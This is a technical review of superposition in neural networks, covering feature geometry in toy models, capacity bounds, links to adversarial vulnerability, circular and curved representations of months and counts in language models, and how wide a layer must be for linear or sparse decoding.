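A plane can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Every pair has cosine −1/2, so when a single feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. But the three directions add up to zero. If all three features are active with equal values, the activation vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

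With five equally important features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the toy model arranged the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have cosine 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and have cosine −0.809. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five inner products are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

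The ReLU removes the two large negative numbers. A bias of −0.309 would also remove the two neighbours' readings, but it would lower the correct reading to 0.691. Making every direction 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447 restores the correct reading to 1 and keeps the others at 0, but a feature with value 0.5 would then read as 0.28. The trained models were a compromise, with slightly longer directions and a slight negative bias.

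The pentagon also depends on the five features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the directions of the other four moved closer to its direction. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Each direction in a pentagon of unit vectors has two overlaps of 0.309 and two of −0.809. Their squares add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5. No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has a smaller total. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, with d > m, the sum over all i ≠ j satisfies

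Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

and for d = 5 and m = 2 the right-hand side is 7.5.

The proof uses the Gram matrix G = WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries of G equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal d/m, which gives d²/m. Subtracting d for the diagonal entries leaves a minimum of d(d − m)/m for the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

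The largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one. Dividing the bound by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs therefore gives the *Welch bound*, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 for sets of signals:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The triangle meets the Welch bound exactly, since its largest overlap and the bound are both 0.5 in size. For the pentagon, the bound is 0.612 but the largest overlap is 0.809 in size. No five directions in a plane can do better, because two of the lines along them must lie within 36 degrees of each other, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809. Five directions in a plane can't meet the Welch bound because it can be met only if d is at most m(m + 1)/2, which is 3 in a plane. The large overlaps do little harm in the toy model because they are negative.

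When d is much larger than m, the Welch bound approaches 1/√m, which is also the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. The squared overlaps of random directions add up to about d(d − 1)/m, which is only 11% above the minimum possible total when d = 10m. A network can therefore get low overlap without arranging its features carefully.

Even when each pair of directions overlaps little, a decoder may not be able to recover the features, depending on which ones are active together. The triangle spreads its three directions as far apart as possible, but their contributions cancel when all three features are equally active.

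### Dividing dimensions among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of the space each feature takes up. The *capacity* of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. A direction orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1, and overlap lowers the figure. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, so each one works like a fraction of a dimension. In the pentagon, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five together use both dimensions.

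Elhage and colleagues define the same quantity under the name *feature dimensionality*. They trained toy models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The capacities clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
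| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30-dimensional space contained many such shapes at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect this geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

Scherlis and colleagues studied a different model, in which they could calculate the best division of capacity exactly. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + … + v_d·f_d², from an m-dimensional representation. The weight vᵢ plays the role of importance. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and M stands for their *fourth moment*, the average value of fᵢ⁴. With the best bias, the expected loss is

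(M − 1)·Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2·Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over i ≠ j. The first term is the error from representing features with the wrong strength, and the second is the error from overlap. A large M makes the first term dominate, so tolerating some overlap to represent more features becomes a good trade.

The threshold is M = 3, the value for a normal distribution. When M ≤ 3, the best solution gives a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and nothing to the rest. When M > 3, features with vᵢ above a cutoff λ each get a whole dimension, those with vᵢ below 2λ/(M − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

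The reason is similar to diminishing returns in economics. Above the threshold, each increase in capacity reduces a feature's error by less than the previous one did, so the network does better by spreading capacity across many features. Below the threshold, each increase reduces the error by more, so the network does better by concentrating capacity on a few features.

Sparsity raises the fourth moment, M, because a rarely active feature must take large values to keep its variance at 1. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, M = 9/(5p). M exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6 and reaches 36 at p = 0.05. At p = 0.05, every feature with a weight between about 6% of λ and λ shares dimensions with other features.

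The number 3 is specific to this loss and shouldn't be assumed for other networks. The geometry doesn't generalize either. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the features that share dimensions form one large group, in which each overlaps with many others, instead of splitting into pairs and pentagons.

What a network stores in superposition also depends on the amount of training data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy model with 10,000 very rare features and two dimensions, trained on a limited set of examples. With few examples, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the activation vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon, because the model had memorized the examples and stored them in superposition. With thousands of examples, feature directions formed a pentagon instead. The model performed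 worst on new inputs when the number of training examples was between these two ranges. In a comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn reports that two-dimensional models switched to storing features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data.

Most of these experiments also assume that features occur independently. Features that tend to occur together can form different arrangements, such as clusters and circles.

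### Sharing without a shortage of room

Superposition is an attractive explanation for polysemantic neurons because it identifies a benefit to mixing features, but neurons can also come to represent several features without any such benefit. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on *incidental polysemanticity*, which arises in layers with m ≥ d, where every feature could have its own orthogonal direction.

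Because training starts from random weights, two features may by chance both begin closest to the same neuron. Training then strengthens both connections, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep both features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues establish this mechanism in simplified settings and also observe it in trained models.

A rough calculation shows how easily such collisions could happen. If each of d features landed on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be d(d − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about five pairs, even though there are ten neurons per feature. Getting the expected number below one would take about 5,000 neurons, far more than the 100 needed to give each feature its own.

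Counting mixed neurons therefore can't show how much superposition a network has. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class in several datasets. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. A shortage of dimensions, accidents of initialization and a rotated set of orthogonal directions would explain this overlap equally well. Neurons that respond to film reviews in general could also explain it.

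### Superposition and the loss of larger models

The loss of language models falls as they get larger, following a fairly regular power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition explains part of this. They used a variant of the toy model in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks weights. With strong decay, the network represented only the most common features. When they reversed the decay, so that training pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all of them.

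With weak superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from features the network has dropped, so the effect of width depends on how common those features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α with α > 1, and the network keeps the m most common features, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For other frequency distributions, the loss may not follow a power law.

With strong superposition, the network drops nothing and the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps are about 1/m in size, so the loss falls as about 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. Only when common features were far more frequent than rare ones did the exponent rise, to about 2(α − 1). (Liu and colleagues explain the two extremes but found the switch between them by experiment.)

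Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. Token frequencies had an α near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. They fitted the losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m raised to some power, and found a power of 0.91 ± 0.04.

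This is close to the prediction, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Random directions would also produce 1/m overlaps, so we can't learn much from them about what training did. The measurements cover only the output head and treat tokens as the features, which is just one possible choice. Larger models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate to the loss from limited width. Changing the interference in a language model while holding its size fixed would test the mechanism better than fitting another exponent.

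### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Superposition suggests one way this could happen. Interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly change many features whose directions overlap with that of a target feature, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up.

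The capacity formula shows how much an attacker gains from superposition. If feature directions have unit length and the model has no ReLU or bias, changing the feature values by a vector δ changes the reading of feature i by the inner product of δ with row i of the Gram matrix. The most damaging δ of a given length is parallel to that row, and it changes the reading by the length of δ times the length of the row. The squared length of the row is Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which equals 1/Cᵢ. With a δ of the same length, an attacker can therefore cause 2.5 times as much squared error in a feature stored in a pentagon as in a feature with its own dimension.

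Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability to adversarial examples in their toy model with the ReLU included. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were cautious about extending this result to real networks because adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. With an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, vulnerability still rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the network used antipodal pairs. They also tested the reverse direction by including attacked inputs in the training data.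 For a given sparsity, this *adversarial training* made the toy models store fewer features per dimension. The resulting models were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same amount of superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked at the arrangement itself. They built small classifiers with more classes than dimensions. Each input contains evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input x to h = Ex, where E is a learned matrix, and scores class i by the inner product wᵢ·h. To favour class a over class b, the best small change to the input is proportional to

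Eᵀ(w_a − w_b)

This generally changes the evidence for other classes too, because their directions overlap with w_a − w_b. Attacks found by repeated gradient steps matched the formula closely, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

The same geometry explained when an attack on one network also fooled another. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing which class had the most evidence, and orthogonal directions made this impossible.

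They next trained vision transformers, which are transformers for image recognition, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks on a ten-class dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The correlation also rose in a network without the narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

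But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, which are enough to give ten classes orthogonal directions. Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. In these classifiers, interference predicts the side effects of an attack much better than it predicts whether the attack will work. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in the settings they controlled, but don't claim that it is necessary.

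Testing the idea in larger networks is harder because nobody knows all their features. Gorton and Lewis used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild activations as sparse sums of learned directions, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. At a given sparsity, it rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that fewer overlapping features are easier to separate. But adversarial training could make activations easier to rebuild for other reasons, and they could not change superposition directly to see whether robustness changed.

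Another measurement gave the opposite result in some cases. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over a sparse autoencoder's learned directions. Adversarial training increased the estimate for simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, but reduced it when tasks were complex or capacity was limited. Both studies depend on what a sparse autoencoder recovers, which may not match the features the network uses.

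## How correlated features are arranged: clusters, circles and curves

The toy models that produced antipodal pairs and pentagons had independent features. If the word "December" gave no information about the word "Christmas", anything December added to the reading of Christmas would be noise, and the network would do best to keep it small or make it negative so that the ReLU removes it. In real text, the two words often occur together. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between such features can be useful, and call this *constructive interference*. When December is present, Christmas is more likely to be present too, so a positive contribution from December pushes the reading of Christmas in the right direction.

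### Two features at 60 degrees

Take two directions at 60 degrees, each with squared length 2/3. Their inner product is 1/3, so the readings are

reading 1 = (2/3)·f₁ + (1/3)·f₂

reading 2 = (1/3)·f₁ + (2/3)·f₂

If both features are 1, both readings are 1. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the readings are 2/3 and 1/3, for a total squared error of 2/9.

Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs. If they are independent, exactly one is active on 9.5% of inputs, and the expected error is 0.021. If each is active on 90% of the inputs where the other is active, exactly one is active on 1% of inputs, and the expected error is 0.002. Orthogonal directions of the same length would give an error of 0.011 in both cases, because every active feature would read as 2/3. The overlap roughly doubles the error for independent features and cuts it to about a fifth for correlated ones.

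Orthogonal directions of length 1 would eliminate the error, but their squared lengths add up to 2 instead of 4/3. Overlap is better only when something penalizes long vectors, as weight decay does, or limits the number of dimensions, as a narrow layer does.

The general case can be understood with *principal component analysis*, which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. In a version of the toy model without the ReLU, the best WᵀW projects the feature values onto their top m principal components. If the values vary only within an m-dimensional space, every reading is exact (after subtracting averages), and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the amount otherwise missing from the reading when wᵢ is shorter than 1. The squared lengths of the directions then add up to m. By contrast, reading each feature separately and filtering out the interference needs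 directions of about unit length, whose squared lengths add up to about d. Real data fit in m dimensions only approximately, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

### Words as features

To see whether training finds such arrangements in text, Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU toy model as before, using words as features. They cut WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each of 10,000 common words is a feature, with a value of 1 if the word occurs in a chunk and 0 if it doesn't, so every feature and every correlation is known.

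In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months, the network placed the features around a circle when the bottleneck had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

On the Wikipedia data with m = 200, word directions formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. At m = 1,000, the months formed a circle in their top two principal components, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed the same way as the months they occur with.

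Given "Christmas" alone, the network returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test chunks that contained the word, the surrounding words made the output more accurate. A chunk that mentions all twelve months doesn't produce a false positive for "Christmas", because contributions from months on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel. The surrounding words mattered even more for "Beatles". The network barely responded to the word alone, but its R² across real chunks was above 0.5 because of related words such as the band members' surnames. A negative bias and the ReLU limited false positives in chunks with those related words but no "Beatles".

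This explains clusters well, but it also makes them weaker evidence than they seem, because a network can place a concept in roughly the right region without storing the concept itself accurately. Words with R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters. At m = 200, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate clusters, although the network recovered many of them poorly.

### Circles without correlations

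Some circles appear even when nothing in the data is correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 on reaching 113, and another to name the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, so no pair was more likely to occur together than any other. The number vectors still formed circles, and the city vectors formed a map.

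In these cases the network needs a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine and cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues call this quantity a *value-coding* feature if a linear readout can recover it, as opposed to a *presence-coding* feature, which indicates whether something is there. A linear readout for city coordinates reached an R² of 0.98 on cities it had not been trained on.

Their test for telling the two apart is to ask whether the arrangement matches what occurs together in the data. If it doesn't, correlations can't explain it, and one can check by intervention whether the network uses the suspected values:

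| Part of the vectors kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% correct | 100% correct |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except those directions | 22% | 3% |

The value-coding directions make up less than a tenth of the dimensions. The test is less decisive when correlations exist. Months occur together in a cyclic pattern, and a language model may also need to calculate with them, so an arrangement that matches the data could still encode a value.

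### The spectrum of a group of features

The Gram matrix WᵀW lists overlaps between pairs, and shuffling the order of the features can hide any groups in it. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, analyse a different matrix, the *frame operator*

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w_d·w_dᵀ

The matrix F has m rows and m columns and does not depend on the order of the features. An *eigenspace* of F is a set of vectors that F scales by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere with each other.

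In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. If all five directions have length 1, F is diagonal with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The plane is one eigenspace and the axis is the other. When a feature lies entirely within one eigenspace, its capacity is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue. Each feature in the triangle therefore has capacity 2/3, and each feature in the pair has capacity 1/2, as in the toy models.

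Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the features' capacities add up to the full m, then each feature lies within a single eigenspace. The capacity of feature i is ‖wᵢ‖⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, with equality only if wᵢ lies in one eigenspace. These upper limits add up to m, so the capacities can add up to m only if every feature attains its limit.

They then trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The total capacity was always close to the number of dimensions, m, although a few features spread over several eigenspaces when features were very sparse. Nobody has shown that language models use their full capacity in this way.

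The spectrum also doesn't show why features share a space. Ivanov and colleagues want to distinguish groups of features packed together to save room from groups whose relationship matters, like the days of the week. But the features in their toy models were independent, so the groups found there reflect packing alone. Two unrelated pairs of features, each like heads and tails, would fall into the same eigenspace if their eigenvalues were equal, even though the pairs don't overlap. Distinguishing the two kinds of group requires information about the data or the computation, which W does not contain.

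### Days and months in language models

A circle of months could be twelve features in a particular arrangement or one feature with two coordinates. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion for distinguishing such cases. A feature with several coordinates is *reducible* if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible, because its sine and cosine are usually both nonzero and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

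Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and examining the activations each group reconstructed. Days of the week and months formed circles in both models. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for days ranked 9th on a score of irreducibility, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups.

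The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues located the circle with a linear probe, moved the activation to the point for a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day or month. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. In a late layer of the same model, the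 activation for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

A model can arrange the months in a circle without using that circle to add them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which arranges the months in a circle, computes six months after August by ordinary addition, getting 14, and then converts 14 to February. The features it adds with have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of a period of 12. This weakens the conclusion Engels and colleagues drew from a closely related model, that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. Their interventions are still good evidence that later layers read the month from the circle.

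### Distances along a curve

Many of these circles bend out of the plane. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the Mistral days and months in three dimensions and found loops that weave up and down, which the usual flat plot hides. This bending may make more functions of a value linearly readable. If a curve has coordinates z and z², for example, a weighted sum can produce any quadratic in z, whereas on a straight line it can produce only linear functions of z.

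Modell and colleagues also ask what distance along such a curve means. Suppose that for nearby values, the cosine between their unit vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance D² between the values, with g(0) = 1. The squared distance between the vectors is

2 − 2g(D²) ≈ −2g′(0)·D²

so each small step along the curve is proportional to the step in the concept. Adding up the steps makes lengths along the whole curve proportional too, even if the straight-line distance between far-apart points is misleading.

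For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation between distance along the curve and distance in the calendar was 0.97. Years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but their spacing did not fit an ordinary timeline. A logarithmic scale, with recent years farther apart, gave a correlation of 0.99. (Modell and colleagues chose that scale after seeing the first one fail, so the figure describes the data better than it tests the theory.)

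### Where the circles come from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mostly on the time between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

They start with word embeddings, for which the inner products of word vectors approximate a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict:

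Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ·Pⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. For the months, each row of this table is the previous row shifted by one place, with the end wrapping around. The eigenvectors of any such symmetric table are sines and cosines, so the vector for month t has coordinates, up to a common factor,

√λ₁·cos(2πt/12), √λ₁·sin(2πt/12), √λ₂·cos(4πt/12), √λ₂·sin(4πt/12), …

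where the λ's are eigenvalues. If words that are close in time occur together most, slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The first two coordinates then trace a circle and the later ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve.

Vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B both matched the predicted shapes. The theory usually predicted the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but not their absolute size. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so much that the regularity does not hold there.

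When Karkada and colleagues erased the table's entries for how often two months appear together, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry the information needed to restore the order. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Gemma's representations have the same shape, but this does not show that the larger model learns it in the same way. When the context makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's arrangement of the months also becomes more circular from layer to layer, which cannot happen with fixed word vectors.

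### Counting characters

Character counts are harder to explain by which words occur together, because the text doesn't state the counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains.

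Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, because a probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily, and the representation can bend in others.

The curve twists because it has to fit 150 distinguishable counts into six dimensions. On a straight line, the counts would need either very small steps or very long vectors, and giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve can keep neighbouring counts similar and distant ones apart, though with some overlap. The cosine between two counts' vectors falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises again. The same pattern appears when you compress an ideal circle of 150 vectors into five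 dimensions.

Removing the count directions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a line of 42 characters and replaced its activations with the average activations for other character counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Many features or one variable

A sparse dictionary trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and blending them reproduces the curve with slight kinks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can divide a curve among several features in this way even if the network has a single variable, so finding ten features is weak evidence that the model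 has ten.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the discrete features and the curve as equivalent descriptions of the same object. The features led them to the mechanism that detects the end of a line, and the curve made it simpler to describe. Certain attention heads (parallel units of an attention module) rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The continuous description explains more here because one rotation works for every width, whereas a description in terms of separate features needs a long list of interactions.

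Whether the months are separate features or values of a single variable depends on whether several can be present at once. If twelve unit vectors are spaced 30 degrees apart in a plane, January plus March equals 1.73 times February. The plane can therefore represent a single month, but "January and March" is indistinguishable from "February, strongly". The chunks in the bag-of-words experiment often mention several months, and a linear decoder recovered each month with an R² of about 0.98, so those months must be separate features that use more than the two dimensions in the picture. The prompts that Engels and colleagues used give only one month, and the angle alone determines the answer, which favours a single variable.

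### What remains of the linear hypothesis

Prieto and colleagues point out that compressing ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce circles, so a circle by itself does not refute the strong linear hypothesis. The interventions on angles and character counts are stronger evidence against the claim that one direction is always enough to represent a feature.

They don't contradict the additive model. Engels and colleagues replace each direction wᵢ with a matrix Vᵢ that has a few columns, and each value fᵢ with a short list of coordinates:

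h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + V_d·f_d

The activation vector is still a sum, and each feature still has its own linear space, but that space can have more than one dimension.

The usual picture, in which doubling a feature's vector means more of the same feature, needs one change. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle. Modell and colleagues avoid this problem by separating a feature's strength, which sets the length of its vector, from its value, which sets the vector's direction within the feature's space. The GPT-2 circles fit this fairly well, since their radius varies with how strongly the feature is active. This looser hypothesis can still be proved wrong, but only if each feature's space is small. A feature allowed all m dimensions of a layer could fit any activation vector, whereas two dimensions for a month or six for a character count is a substantive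 claim about a layer with thousands.

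## Reading a stored feature back: decoders and probes

Whether a feature counts as recoverable depends on the decoder, and the antipodal pair from the toy models is the smallest example. There, h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 when only f₁ is active, although the correct value is 1, and −0.45 when only f₂ is active, although the correct value is 0. The R² of this estimate is the squared correlation between f₁ and h:

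R² = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

The p cancels, so making the features rarer doesn't help. By contrast, the ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as p falls.

Shi and colleagues derive a similar limit for larger layers. Suppose the d features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a linear decoder reads them along the columns v₁, …, v_d of a matrix V. Apart from constants, its output is VᵀWf, so every reading is exact only if VᵀW is the identity matrix. But VᵀW has rank at most m, and the matrix of that rank closest to the identity still leaves a total squared error of (d − m) times the variance of one feature. The average R² is therefore at most m/d. This limit is 1/2 for the antipodal pair and 1/10 for a layer with ten times as many features as dimensions.

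These figures make linear decoders look worse than they are, because small errors lower R² sharply when a feature is rare. A feature that equals 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001. If every reading is off by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01, which is ten times the variance, so R² is about −9. But checking whether the reading exceeds 0.5 still gives the right answer on every input.

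### How wide the layer has to be

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often conflate. *Linear representation* is the additive model, h = Wf. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a readout direction vᵢ for which vᵢ·h is close to fᵢ. They ask how small m, the dimension of h, can be if we choose W and the directions vᵢ freely. Every reading must be within ε of the correct value on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

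For a fixed error tolerance ε, a width m proportional to k²·log d is enough. If the entries of W are chosen at random from +1/√m and −1/√m, and each feature is read along its own direction, then with high probability all the overlaps between directions are smaller than a chosen μ once m is somewhat larger than 4·log(d)/μ². At most k features are active, so the total interference is at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference below ε and makes the required width proportional to k²·log(d)/ε².

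No other choice of W and V does much better. For a fixed ε, the width must be at least proportional to

(k²/log k) · log(d/k)

The proof uses the matrix VᵀW, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a matrix has a sizeable off-diagonal entry if its rank is low. VᵀW has rank at most m, and so does its block for any subset of the features. If m is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it this strongly. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly those k active causes an error above ε.

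*Sparse optimisation* can work with a width proportional to k·log(d/k). The standard version, *basis pursuit*, picks the list of feature values f′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy Wf′ = h. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (0.71, 0.71). Giving the third feature the value 1 produces this activation with a sum of 1, while giving the first two features the value 0.71 produces it with a sum of 1.42. Basis pursuit therefore returns the third feature alone, which is correct if only one feature is active. It fails when the first two features both equal 1, because giving the third feature the value 1.41 produces the same activation with a sum of 1.41 instead of 2.

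To rule out such failures, W has to keep the representations of different sparse inputs apart. Two inputs with k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so the usual condition, called the *restricted isometry property*, is that W roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Suitable random matrices have this property with high probability. The triangle from the toy models lacks it because its three feature vectors cancel when the features have equal values.

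*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and about 20,000 for a linear decoder, and a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies in between. Both estimates are rough because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1. Garg and colleagues also prove their bound for feature values only when the tolerance exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√d. That is about 2.2 in this example, which is more than the whole range from −1 to 1.

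The two widths are consistent because they apply to different kinds of decoder. A linear decoder reads feature i along the same vᵢ whatever else is active, so vᵢ must work even for the worst possible set of k other features. Sparse optimisation solves for all the active features together, separately for each input, so it can account for the other features' contributions instead of treating them as noise. But it requires W and usually takes many steps. A network's next layer computes only weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, so it may be unable to use information that only a sparse solver can extract.

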